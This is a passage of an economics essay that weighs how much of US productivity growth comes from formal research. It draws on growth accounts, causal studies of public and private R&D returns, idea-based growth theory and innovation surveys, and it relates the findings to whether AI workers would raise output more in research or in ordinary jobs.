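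The shares of growth that depend on each ultimate cause also don't add up to 100%. In the calculation with a labor share of 0.6, formal research accounts for 0.67 points of growth, including 0.27 from the capital investment it induced. The economy would lose all 0.67 points without the research, and 0.27 without the induced investment. Adding these losses would count the 0.27 points twice, because they required both the research and the investment.

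### Past shares and the next dollar

A defender of Erdil and Barnett could accept all of this and reply that a cause can be necessary without being the best place for more effort. A bakery needs yeast to make bread, but if it already has plenty, another packet is worth almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) describes research as one of the main drivers of technological breakthroughs and, without contradiction, cites an analysis in which research added only 0.08 to 0.38 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1988 and 2023.

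The reply is correct, but it applies to the 20% as much as to the 35%. Both are shares of past growth, and an input's contribution to past growth is its output elasticity multiplied by how fast it grew. If a country's research stock stayed the same size for 30 years, research would contribute nothing to the country's growth over that time, even though its technology might still depend on that stock and more research might still be very productive.

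The elasticity is more useful than the share for deciding where to put more resources. US research stocks grew by about 4% a year from 1987 to 2016, so a contribution of 0.4 points implies an elasticity of about 0.1. That is close to the 0.12 that Erdil and Barnett guessed, and far below labor's 0.6.

But a 1% increase in research costs much less than a 1% increase in labor or capital. Erdil and Barnett put private research spending at about $1 trillion a year. Public research is about a quarter of all research spending, which brings the total to roughly $1.3 trillion. Private and public research together added 0.4 points of growth, or about 0.30 points per trillion dollars. Capital deepening added about 0.95 points for $5 trillion, or 0.19 points per trillion. Research therefore contributed about 1.6 times as much growth per dollar, even though it contributed less than half as much in total.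 These are averages, and an additional dollar of research could add less growth if many laboratories are already working on the same problems.

The same distinction applies to AI workers. With capital fixed, AI workers equal to 1% of the general payroll would add 0.6% to output in ordinary jobs or, as calculated earlier, eventually up to 2.4% in research. Once firms have bought the machines needed for the higher output, both gains grow by the same factor of 1 ÷ 0.6, to 1% and 4%. Counting this capital response raises research's share of past growth from 21% to 35%, but it doesn't change which use of AI workers adds more. That depends on how much output rises when a country does more research, which economists can estimate better from actual changes in research spending than from growth accounts.

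## Causal studies of what research spending returns

Growth accounts assume a return on research. To measure that return, economists need changes in research spending that were unrelated to the economy's prospects, because governments and companies often spend more when growth already looks likely. They have found such changes in federal budget decisions and in tax law. Their estimates are higher than the returns BLS assumes, but using them raises the estimated share of US growth that comes from research less than one might expect.

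### Reading the reasons behind federal budgets

US public research and productivity growth both slowed after the late 1960s, but so did growth in companies' own research and in public infrastructure, so the shared slowdown doesn't show that one caused the other. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore looked for budget changes that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the economy. Erdil and Barnett took their figure for public research from this study.

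The study covers the research budgets of five agencies from 1947 to 2019: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation. Together they usually account for about 90% of federal research spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every year in which an agency's research budget rose by at least 5% after inflation or fell by at least 2.5%. There were 257 such changes, about two-thirds of them increases.

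For each change, they read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made it. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus package and energy research after the 1970s oil shock. They treated the rest as exogenous, meaning that short-run economic conditions did not cause them. For example, Congress created NASA because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and cancer research grew because Nixon had declared a "war on cancer". Cuts meant to reduce the deficit over the long run also counted as exogenous.

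A harder problem is that Congress might fund a field because a breakthrough already seems near, in which case productivity would have risen anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore control for past productivity, existing research stocks and share prices in technology-heavy industries, since investors tend to spot promising technologies early. No set of controls can rule the problem out completely. Their results were almost the same when they used all the budget changes instead of sorting them by motive.

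### A wait of about a decade

Research spending takes a long time to raise productivity. The stock of government research peaks eight to ten years after an increase in nondefense budgets. TFP barely moves for several years and then climbs. After 15 years, it is about 0.2% higher for each 1% increase in the research stock at its peak. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that the intermediate steps come in a plausible order, with more researchers at work after three to eight years and more valuable patents after seven to 13.

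Companies also end up with almost 0.2% more machinery, buildings and other capital, while hours worked stay flat. This is direct evidence that better technology induces investment. But labor productivity rises by only about 0.25%, or 1.25 times the TFP gain. If capital grew in proportion to output, it would rise by about 1.67 times the TFP gain. Capital may take more than 15 years to catch up, or the 1.67 multiplier may be somewhat too large. The estimates are probably too imprecise to tell.

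The study detected no lasting gain from defense research. TFP rose for a few years after defense increases, but the long-run estimates are slightly negative and very uncertain. The estimated output elasticity is −0.13, with a 95% interval from −1.20 to 0.04. There are good reasons to expect a small effect. Secrecy slows the spread of military technology, and about 86% of the defense research budget has gone to development, mostly of weapons, rather than to basic or applied research. But some military research may take longer than 15 years to reach the civilian economy, and the method would miss those gains.

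To calculate a return on nondefense research, Fieldhouse and Mertens first subtract the effect of schools, roads and other public infrastructure, which also expands after research budgets grow. The remaining effect implies an output elasticity of 0.11, meaning that a 1% increase in the stock of government research eventually raises annual output by about 0.11%. That stock equals only about 6% of GDP, so the increase costs 0.06% of GDP and the return is roughly 180%. Their preferred estimate is 171%, and the reliable estimates range from 140% to 210%.

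These figures look implausibly high beside the 10% return that BLS assumes for public research, partly because the two use different rates of depreciation. Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that government research loses about 16% of its value each year, while BLS assumes that basic research loses none. Discounting future gains at 7% a year puts both on the same scale. A dollar of public research is then worth $7.43 at the 171% return, about five times the maximum of $1.43 at the BLS rate.

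Much of the evidence comes from the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA's budgets, the elasticity stays at 0.11, but the range of plausible values widens considerably. When they drop the late 1950s and early 1960s, the result is only marginally significant. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, found that US TFP also rose after increases in nondefense public R&D between 1980 and 2019, though their estimate of the gain was less precise.

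### What the revision does to the 20%

Erdil and Barnett used an early version of the study. In the December 2023 version, Fieldhouse and Mertens attributed a quarter of postwar TFP growth to public research and put its return at 150% to 300%. In the December 2025 version they attribute a fifth, with a return of 140% to 210%. Erdil and Barnett also applied the quarter to growth since 1988, although it was an average for the whole postwar period, including decades when public research grew much faster. The revised version makes it possible to check what difference this makes:

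| | TFP growth, points a year | From public nondefense research | Share of TFP growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1969 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 26% |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 22% |

Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates of public research's contribution barely change Erdil and Barnett's result. If public research accounted for a fifth of Erdil and Barnett's 0.8 points of TFP growth, it would contribute 0.16 points, and formal research's share of labor productivity growth would fall from 21% to 19%. But the estimate for the later decades alone is 0.19 points a year, very close to the 0.2 that Erdil and Barnett used. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute only about 18% of TFP growth since 1990 to public research, rather than the quarter that Erdil and Barnett's figures imply. Their measure of TFP offsets this smaller share because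 it grew faster than the official one, at about 1.0% a year.

Statistical uncertainty affects these estimates more than the revision does. The 95% interval for the elasticity runs from 0.09 to 0.15, which puts the contribution of public research at 0.16 to 0.26 points and the share of all formal research at 19% to 24%. These ranges apply only if an elasticity estimated largely from Cold War budgets still holds.

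The study also helps with double counting. Each extra dollar of federal nondefense research capital raises privately funded research capital by at most 20 cents. If most of the benefit came through companies' own research, the private response should be larger, so an overlap of half between the public and private contributions looks too high.

### Gains in other countries

Fieldhouse and Mertens count only gains within the United States. De Souza and colleagues used the same budget changes to estimate effects on TFP in 69 other countries between 1980 and 2019. After an increase in US research budgets equal to 1% of the federal research stock, average foreign TFP gradually rose, by about 1% at its peak after 12 years. The largest gains, which peaked at about 1.8%, were in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nondefense research again had more lasting effects than defense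 research. Companies in other rich countries responded by doing more research of their own rather than less.

De Souza and colleagues then weighted the gains from nondefense research by the size of each economy. The worldwide gain was 1.8 to 2.2 times the US gain, depending on which years' GDP they used as weights. On this estimate, the US keeps 45% to 57% of the benefit of its public nondefense research. They consider the worldwide figure a lower bound, partly because many countries are missing from the sample.

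All 69 countries experienced the same US budget changes in the same years, so they aren't 69 independent tests. If an unrelated event raised productivity around the world a decade after a US budget increase, it could be mistaken for a spillover. De Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error do not account for shocks that countries share.

A national growth account leaves out these foreign gains. The 20% is unaffected because it is a share of American growth, but the accounts may show only about half of what US public research is worth to the world. The US probably benefits from foreign research too. If a German laboratory's discovery makes American factories more productive, US accounts record the gain as TFP growth but do not attribute it to research. Part of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to management, diffusion and learning by doing may therefore come from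 formal research in other countries. De Souza and colleagues do not estimate how much.

### How much of the benefit companies keep

The best-known causal estimate for private research comes from Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen's *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). When one company does more research, other companies may learn from it, but they may also lose customers to its better products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring how similar companies were in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the markets they sold to, since companies can be similar in one and not the other.

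They also needed changes in research spending that did not simply reflect a company's good prospects, so they used federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. They estimated a social return of 55% a year, of which the company doing the research kept about 21 percentage points.

In an update with data up to 2015, Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) found a social return of nearly 60% and a private return of about 14%. Spillovers were about as large as they had been in the 1980s. *Spillovers, Linkages, and Productivity Growth in the US Economy, 1958 to 2007*, a study of trade between industries, found a similar social return of 59%, though it had nothing like the tax credits to separate cause from correlation.

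The gap between social and private returns is therefore 34 points in the original estimates and about 44 in the update. BLS assumes a gap of 30. Putting the larger gaps into its formula raises the contribution of private spillovers from 0.2 points a year to between 0.23 and 0.29. With 0.19 points for public research and 0.12 for the return that companies keep, the total is 0.54 to 0.60 points, or 28% to 32% of labor productivity growth. The conversion is rough because the studies and BLS use different depreciation rates.

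Research can return 55% and still account for less than a third of growth because, in official accounts, most new research counts as a replacement for older research. US companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research, in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. If every dollar instead permanently raised output by 55 cents a year, private research alone would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, almost all of the growth in labor productivity.

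### Starting from the assumption that research causes all growth

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers began by assuming that research spending causes all long-run growth in income per person, then calculated the return this implies. This let them avoid tracing spillovers from one company to another.

If the US stopped all research for one year, it would save about 2.7% of GDP, the amount it spends on research. It would also miss a year of growth, so income would be about 1.8% lower in every later year. This implies that research returns 1.8 ÷ 2.7, or 67% a year. At a discount rate of 5% a year, each dollar of research yields about $13 in benefits.

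The calculation accounts for imitation, duplicated work and customers taken from rivals, because it uses only the growth that the whole economy achieved. But it can't show that research causes most growth, because it assumes this. Jones and Summers relaxed the assumptions in several ways, such as allowing for delays and counting the cost of the new machinery that growth requires. Even under very conservative assumptions, they found it hard to get the benefit below $4 per dollar. Including health gains or benefits to other countries could raise it above $20.

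Their formula also works with smaller shares of growth, including Erdil and Barnett's:

| Share of growth caused by research | Yearly return, no delay | Yearly return, ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 67% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 20% | 13% | 7% |

With a 20% share and a ten-year delay, research earns about 7%, the same as the average return on capital in the US national accounts. This is the least favorable case for research, because the 20% leaves out the return that companies keep and the investment that research induces, and most private research produces returns sooner. Even if Erdil and Barnett's share is correct, the average dollar of research probably returns at least as much to the economy as the average dollar of capital.

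Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, checked whether the estimates were consistent with each other. If private research returns 55% and all research returns 67%, government research must return 81%. If nondefense government research returns 171%, defense research must return just under 10%, which is plausible.

But the 67% holds only if research causes all growth. If it caused half, the return on all research would be 33%. Nondefense public research made up about a fifth of research spending, so at a return of 171% it would contribute 35 percentage points, which would imply a negative return on private research. This more likely means that the percentages are not comparable than that research causes most growth. Jones and Summers divide by yearly spending, while the 171% is a return on a depreciating stock that includes software. Fieldhouse and Mertens list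 this difference among their caveats.

### Why research budgets cannot reveal the total

As a cross-check, Erdil and Barnett noted that the US spends about five times as much on capital as on private research, and that capital also contributes about five times as much to growth. Large spillovers from research undermine that comparison.

Suppose a bakery can spend $100 on either an oven or a chemist. The chemist's yeast would earn the bakery $21 a year and its rivals another $34, the split that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's estimates imply. The bakery compares only the $21 with what the oven would earn, so it would make the same choice whether its rivals gained nothing or $340. An economist can therefore use its budget to infer what research is worth to the bakery, but not what it is worth to everyone else.

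The same reasoning applies to the national figures. If companies invest until the last dollar earns the same return on capital as on research, and if both lose value at the same rate, then a spending ratio of five to one implies that capital's private contribution is five times as large. The total contribution of research is its private contribution multiplied by the ratio of social to private returns, which is about 2.6 in the 2013 estimates and about 4 in the 2019 update. Capital's lead then shrinks from five to one to between 1.9 and 1.2 to one.

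Since capital deepening contributes about 0.95 points a year, private research would contribute between 0.5 and 0.8 points. These are poor estimates, because research loses value much faster than buildings do, and the upper one would equal all of TFP growth. Even so, the same spending figures are compatible with a contribution of 0.2 points or one several times as large. A fairer comparison would use only the returns that companies keep on each kind of investment. Research then contributes 0.12 points and other capital about 0.83, or about seven times as much, which no longer matches the ratio of spending.

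In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that most of research's contribution goes to others rather than to the company that pays for it. They also consider the objection that these spillovers explain why research spending is so low. They answer that TFP differs between places and periods for too many other reasons for research to explain most of the variation. That may be true, but it is a separate argument and does not fix the comparison of budgets.

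The same spillovers do support another of their predictions, that AI systems will earn most of their revenue outside research. A company will pay no more for AI researchers than it can earn from their discoveries. If companies keep a quarter to two-fifths of the benefit, as these estimates suggest, they will use less AI for research than would be best for the economy. AI companies' revenue will then understate the value of research automation, just as research budgets now understate the value of research.

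## Growth theory that makes research the source of long-run growth

Growth theorists ask what could keep incomes rising for centuries, whereas growth accounts cover only immediate causes and studies of research budgets measure what a somewhat larger budget adds. In one influential family of models, more machines and more schooling raise income only up to a limit, so lasting growth must come from new ideas. Economists who use these models attribute between half and four-fifths of US growth since 1950 to ideas, although they use much the same data as Erdil and Barnett.

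### Why an idea is not like an oven

To double its output, a bakery needs twice as many bakers and ovens, but it doesn't need a second recipe. Economists call a recipe nonrival because any number of bakers can use it at once without using it up. Paul Romer built a growth model on this property in 1990 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2018. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of office software, where a million workers need a million computers but programmers only have to write the spreadsheet program once.

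Nonrival ideas produce increasing returns. Twice as many bakers with twice as many ovens bake twice as much bread from the old recipe, and more than twice as much from a better one. Adding ovens raises income per person only if there are more ovens per person, whereas one new idea can raise everyone's income, however large the population. A larger population also contains more people who might find new ideas.

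### The idea production function

Most of these models describe research with one equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β is the diminishing returns parameter, which measures how fast research gets harder as technology improves.

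Romer's model has a β of zero, so research never gets harder. A fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate permanently. But in 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously and growth had not. Jones (2002) reports in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that the share of US workers in formal research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to a little over 0.75%. Yet income per person stayed close to the 1.8% yearly growth trend it had followed for 125 years.

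Jones's solution was to make β positive, which turns Romer's model into one of semi-endogenous growth. Ideas still drive long-run growth, but they get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more research effort. For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the second at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives:

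long-run growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort ÷ β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows 3% a year. Technology then grows 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. Once it has doubled, maintaining 1% growth takes eight times as much research effort (2³), which is about how much research effort increases over 70 years at 3% a year.

If a government permanently doubles the number of researchers, technology grows 2% a year at first. The extra growth shrinks as research gets harder, and half of it is gone after about 14 years. Growth eventually returns to 1% a year, but technology stays 26% more advanced than it would have been. In Romer's model, the same policy would raise growth forever.

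Research effort can grow faster than the population for a long time, but not indefinitely, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. In this theory, long-run growth therefore depends on population growth. The relevant population is that of all the countries that contribute new ideas, since Luxembourg's growth, for example, does not come only from its own researchers.

### Why the same data can give 20% or 80%

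Jones (2002) applied the theory to US growth. He counted researchers in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and split the increase in their number into growth in the workforce and in research intensity, the share of workers who do research. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, extended the calculation to 2007. In a 2022 review, Jones gave a rougher version that also accounts for better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

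| Share of US growth | Jones, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since the 1950s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising research intensity | 49% | 58% | 35% |
| Growing workforce, hence more researchers | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| All ideas | 65% | 79% | 50% |
| Education and other worker skills | 32% | about 20% | 25% |
| Everything else | 3% | about 0% | 25% |

The columns for earlier years break down growth in output per hour, and the last column breaks down growth in GDP per person. Both growth rates are about 2% a year. "Everything else" in the last column is more people in work (10%) and better use of talent (15%).

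In this theory, only a growing workforce can sustain growth forever, and it accounts for at most about a fifth of past growth. Most of the rest came from more years of school and a larger share of workers in research, neither of which can rise without limit. Fernald and Jones concluded that growth was likely to slow at some point, unless countries such as China and India supplied many more researchers or machines took over some human work.

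Erdil and Barnett's own numbers show how these shares can be so much larger than theirs. They get 21% by attributing half of TFP growth to formal research. Attributing all of TFP growth to it would double the share to 42%, and adding the capital investment that better technology induces would raise it to 70%.

The capital correction has good evidence behind it, but crediting research with all TFP growth is an assumption. Fernald and Jones calculated that technology grew 1.61% a year while the number of researchers grew 4.2%. They divided the first rate by the second to get 0.38, and used that as the percentage gain in technology from 1% more researchers. Multiplying 0.38 by 4.2% then returns 1.61%, so the method guarantees that research explains all the growth in technology. Jones calculated in 2002 that if a quarter of growth came from outside the model, education and research intensity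 together would still account for at least 60%. That is reassuring about the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether a quarter is the right amount to leave out.

The theory also defines research more broadly than the statistics do. In the model, R is everyone who looks for better ways to do things. Official figures mostly cover scientists and engineers with degrees, and Jones notes that they probably missed the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, and people who develop new fruit drinks. Starting a company arguably counts as research too. If much of the search for ideas happens outside research budgets, ideas could account for most growth and formal research for only a fifth.

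### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested Romer's assumption that β is zero in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of technology by the effective number of researchers and called the result research productivity, which would stay constant if β were zero. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, since a budget that grows only as fast as salaries doesn't pay for any more researchers.

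The 2017 working paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that US research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity is TFP growth divided by research effort, so the rise in effort accounts for most of the fall. The rest comes from TFP growth, which dropped by a little less than half. The economy-wide estimate of β is about 3.1 if λ is 1.

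National research productivity could fall even if research on each product were as productive as ever, because researchers might be spread across more products. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined single technologies, and found that research productivity had fallen there too. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity called Moore's law, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds, and at a similar rate for treatments for cancer and heart disease.

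β measures how fast research productivity falls relative to the progress made, so a fast fall can still mean a low β. Research productivity in chips dropped 6.8% a year, but chip density grew 35% a year, so β is only about 0.2. For corn and soybeans, it is 6 or 7. Across the whole economy, a β of 3.1 means that after technology doubles, the same percentage gain takes almost nine times as much research.

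Erdil and Barnett object that these economy-wide estimates rest on an "unsupported assumption" that research inputs drive all TFP growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that some TFP growth may come from resources moving to better uses, but argued that no reasonable adjustment for this would reverse the decline in research productivity. They are surely right, since the decline is by a factor of 41. The adjustment still matters a great deal for estimating how much research adds to output. If half of the measured growth had other causes, 1% more research would raise technology by only about half as much as these estimates imply.

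### Other explanations for slow growth

Researchers also need equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added laboratories, computers and other research capital to the equation and estimated it for the US from 1968 to 2019. They found an elasticity of substitution between research capital and researchers of 0.7 to 0.8. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output. They estimated that capital was the scarcer input, so hiring more scientists without better laboratories brought disappointing results.

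They measured ideas by patent applications instead of TFP growth, and found that applications per researcher rose by about 1.1% a year. This is compatible with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, who define an idea as a percentage improvement. If we divide new patents by the stock of existing patents to get a percentage, research productivity falls by about 1.3% a year. Since that stock grew 2.4% a year, the implied β is around 0.5. A researcher can therefore produce more inventions than before while each one adds a smaller percentage to what people already know. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies may have become more inclined to patent.

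*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) linked patents to confidential census records for nearly all US companies with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Patents per research dollar rose, as did widely cited and breakthrough patents per dollar. When a company increased its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% in the early years and 0.48% in the later ones. Companies whose patent holdings grew tended to raise their sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. After 2002, other influences common to all companies held growth down.

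Fort and colleagues don't identify those influences, which could include regulation or market structure. They could also include weaker spillovers from other companies' ideas, in which case part of the problem would still lie in research. The paper's estimates are also correlations, but they make it harder to infer the productivity of research from national growth alone, which is how the β of 3.1 was estimated.

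The disagreement matters for AI because, if growth is slow only because each researcher achieves less, a large supply of AI researchers is the obvious remedy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* uses the new findings to question that conclusion, since more ideas may do little if something else keeps them from raising output. The group employs Nathan Goldschlag, who worked on the study.

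Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, suggest how research could be effective for companies but disappointing for the economy. In US manufacturing, companies' return on research roughly doubled from 1976 to 2018. Ando and colleagues infer that inventions also became obsolete faster, as rivals replaced one another's products. A company can then gain a lot from an invention while the economy gains only the difference between the new product and the one it displaced. Ando and colleagues add that managers would be unlikely to have kept raising research budgets if research productivity had been falling 8–10% a year, as estimates for individual companies imply.

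Research money may also go to the wrong companies. In an efficient market, an extra research dollar would earn about the same everywhere, because companies with better opportunities would expand their research until their advantage disappeared. *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?* (Lehr, 2026) compares the value of patents with research spending at US-listed companies from 1975 to 2014. It finds large differences between companies in patent value per research dollar, and these lasted for years. Lehr attributes 32% of the recent slowdown in TFP growth to the widening of these differences, or about 20% on the most cautious estimate. Errors in measuring patent values could create false differences, so the cautious figure deserves some weight. β could still be positive if Lehr is right, but it would account for less of the slowdown.

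### What the elasticities compare

Erdil and Barnett compare an output elasticity of about 0.6 for labor with one of 0.12 for research, which rises to about 0.3 if research drives all TFP growth. The 0.3 follows from the β of 3.1. In the long run, technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ ÷ β, so if λ is 1, the elasticity is 1 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.32.

An elasticity is an input's contribution to growth divided by the input's own growth. The figures of 0.12 and 0.32 differ mainly because the first is calculated by attributing half of TFP growth to research and the second by attributing all of it, so neither is independent evidence of how important research has been.

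Evidence from research budgets suggests an elasticity in between. Government nondefense research alone has an estimated elasticity of 0.11, which would leave almost nothing for private research if the total were 0.12. In the official accounts, private research contributes 0.32 percentage points a year to growth, including the return that companies keep, while its stock grows 4.3% a year. Dividing the contribution by the stock's growth gives an elasticity of about 0.07 for private research, which brings the total to roughly 0.18. This total is only a rough guide because it combines studies that measure research stocks differently.

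Comparing elasticities also leaves out time. An extra baker immediately raises output by the same amount every year, while an extra researcher adds little in the first year but makes discoveries that accumulate and that everyone can keep using. The table shows what happens if AI workers equal to 1% of the general payroll either take ordinary jobs or join the research staff, expanding it by 20%. The figures come from solving the idea production function year by year, with a λ of 1, capital fixed and every discovery in use immediately. The calculation is based on research having already been raising output by 0.4% a year where its elasticity is 0.12, and by 1% a year where it is 0.32.

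| Gain in output after | Ordinary jobs | Research, elasticity 0.12 | Research, elasticity 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 30 years | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Long run | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.1% |

In the table, research overtakes ordinary work within about ten years, even at Erdil and Barnett's elasticity. In practice it would take longer, because discoveries take years to reach factories and hospitals.

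The result can change when AI workers are plentiful. If they equaled the entire human workforce in number, putting them in ordinary jobs would double the supply of labor and raise output by about 52%, with capital fixed. Putting them in research would increase the staff 21-fold, which would eventually raise output by 44% at an elasticity of 0.12 or by 167% at 0.32. The 167% gain assumes that laboratories expand along with the staff. If they did not, and if researchers and equipment began equally important with an elasticity of substitution of 0.75, the 21-fold increase in researchers would have the same effect as about a threefold increase in both researchers and equipment. The long-run gain would then be about 45%, slightly less than in ordinary jobs.

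Erdil and Barnett's ranking therefore depends heavily on whether AI can build and run laboratories, which is ordinary work by their definition.

### How broad automation can also accelerate growth

Erdil and Barnett's forecast of much faster growth relies on the same increasing returns as the theory they criticize. Doubling workers, machines and research effort eventually more than doubles output. Output rises to about 2.5 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.32 for research, and to almost 2.2 times with an elasticity of 0.12.

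Today an economy can't turn extra output into more human workers. Companies can buy more machines, but without more people to run them, each new machine adds less output than the last. If AI could do every job, companies could use the extra output to buy AI workers as well as machines, and this limit would disappear.

Suppose such an economy has $100 of capital, including its AI workers, and produces $33 of output a year. It reinvests a fifth of its output, or $6.70, while $5 of capital wears out, so its capital grows 1.7% a year. If better technology doubles output to $67, investment rises to $13.30 and capital grows 8.3% a year. Fernald and Jones derive the general result that once capital replaces labor entirely, each improvement in technology raises the growth rate, not only the level of output. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on β and on which tasks still need people.

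The improvements can come from production as well as from laboratories. Jones points out that older models of learning by doing have the same increasing returns. A larger automated economy would produce more, so its methods would improve faster, even if its research budget never grew. Growth theory gives strong reasons to think that new ideas sustain long-run growth, but it works equally well whether those ideas come from funded research or from workers who find better methods on the job.

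## Surveys and factory records of innovation outside research budgets

Whether an improvement counts as formal research depends on how people arrived at it, not on its value. A chemist who spends a budgeted year developing a faster yeast is doing formal research. Suppose a baker notices that loaves at the back of the oven burn and starts turning the trays halfway through. That isn't formal research, even if it saves more bread than the yeast adds. Erdil and Barnett's argument depends on improvements like the baker's adding up to a great deal. Growth accounts can't show whether they do, but surveys of firms and records of individual factories come closer.

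### What the official definition leaves out

Many countries collect research statistics by the rules in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. To count as research, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic and reproducible. A company's findings have to be new to its whole industry, which excludes copying a rival's product or taking it apart to see how it works. To be systematic, the work must be planned and budgeted, with records kept. Others must also be able to reproduce the results, so a useful technique that only a bakery's night shift knows doesn't count.

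Most of the difficult cases lie between the laboratory and the shop floor:

| Work | Does it count as research? |
| --- | --- |
| Building and testing a prototype | Yes, until the prototype passes its tests |
| Running a pilot plant | Yes, while the main purpose is to learn from it |
| Product design | Only the design work that a research project needs |
| Trial production | Only if it leads to further design and engineering |
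| Tuning machines for speed and efficiency | No |
| Finding and fixing faults in production | No, unless a fault prompts new research |
| Customizing software for a particular user | No, unless it significantly improves the underlying program |

An engineer might spend weeks finding the settings at which an automatic welder runs fastest. The OECD uses almost exactly this example of work that doesn't count as research and development, because the aim by then is to start production rather than improve the product. It also excludes ordinary business software that programmers write with known methods and existing tools.

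Some of the missing work meets the official definition of research. Small and medium-sized engineering firms usually have no research department, and they often record their research under "design and drawing". The rules require firms to include the part of this work that went into prototypes, but a firm that has never recorded that part separately could easily report nothing.

Engineers, technicians and programmers do a large amount of technical work outside research budgets, as part of their ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett would count AI doing this work as broad automation. But much of the work would not exist without research, such as tuning a welder for a new car that someone first had to develop.

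### Where manufacturers get their new products

Research is only one of the activities that lead to innovation, which the OECD defines as putting new or significantly improved products on the market, or finding better ways to make and deliver them. Firms also innovate by buying machinery, training staff and designing products, and the OECD says some firms, especially small ones, develop products without doing any research.

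In 2010, Arora, Cohen and Walsh surveyed more than 5,000 US manufacturers about where their new products from the previous three years had come from (*The Acquisition and Commercialization of Invention in American Manufacturing*, 2014). According to *Where Do New Products Come From?* (2014), a summary of the survey by the think tank ITIF, 43% of the firms had introduced a new product, but only 18% had introduced one that was new to its market. The other 25% had introduced only products that customers could already buy elsewhere. More than half of the firms with new products were therefore spreading existing technology, and the novelty rule excludes most such imitation from research.

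Among the 18% of firms whose products were new to the market, 49% told Arora and colleagues that their most important one had originated outside the firm, notably with customers, suppliers or technology specialists. Arora and colleagues estimate that without these outside sources, 10% of firms would have innovated. The share would have been about 9% if every firm that relied on an outsider had given up, so the estimate implies that very few of those firms would have developed their own replacement.

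Technology specialists and suppliers may well run laboratories, so the 49% can't be read as the share of innovation that happens without research. Customers fit Erdil and Barnett's picture better, since a company that adapts a machine to its own needs probably doesn't think of this as research. Customers were also the most frequent outside source, but Arora and colleagues found that inventions from technology specialists tended to be worth more.

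That result is a reason for caution about innovation surveys in general. Even an exact count of the innovating firms that do no research would not show their share of the gains, because it would give a bakery with a new bread the same weight as a drugmaker with a new medicine.

Factory accounts can measure efficiency gains directly. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, had free access to thirty years of cost records from several plants where the chemical company DuPont made rayon, an artificial fiber. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the increase in efficiency. This is good evidence that the plants did not become more efficient merely by getting bigger or buying more of the same equipment. It is weaker evidence about the contribution of research, because technical change includes changes made by plant engineers, such as moving a valve, as well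 as new processes from a company laboratory.

### Learning curves

Costs often keep falling for years after a product's launch. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed US aircraft production, proposed that the cost of building a given aircraft in a given plant falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The formula is now known as Wright's law, or the learning curve:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

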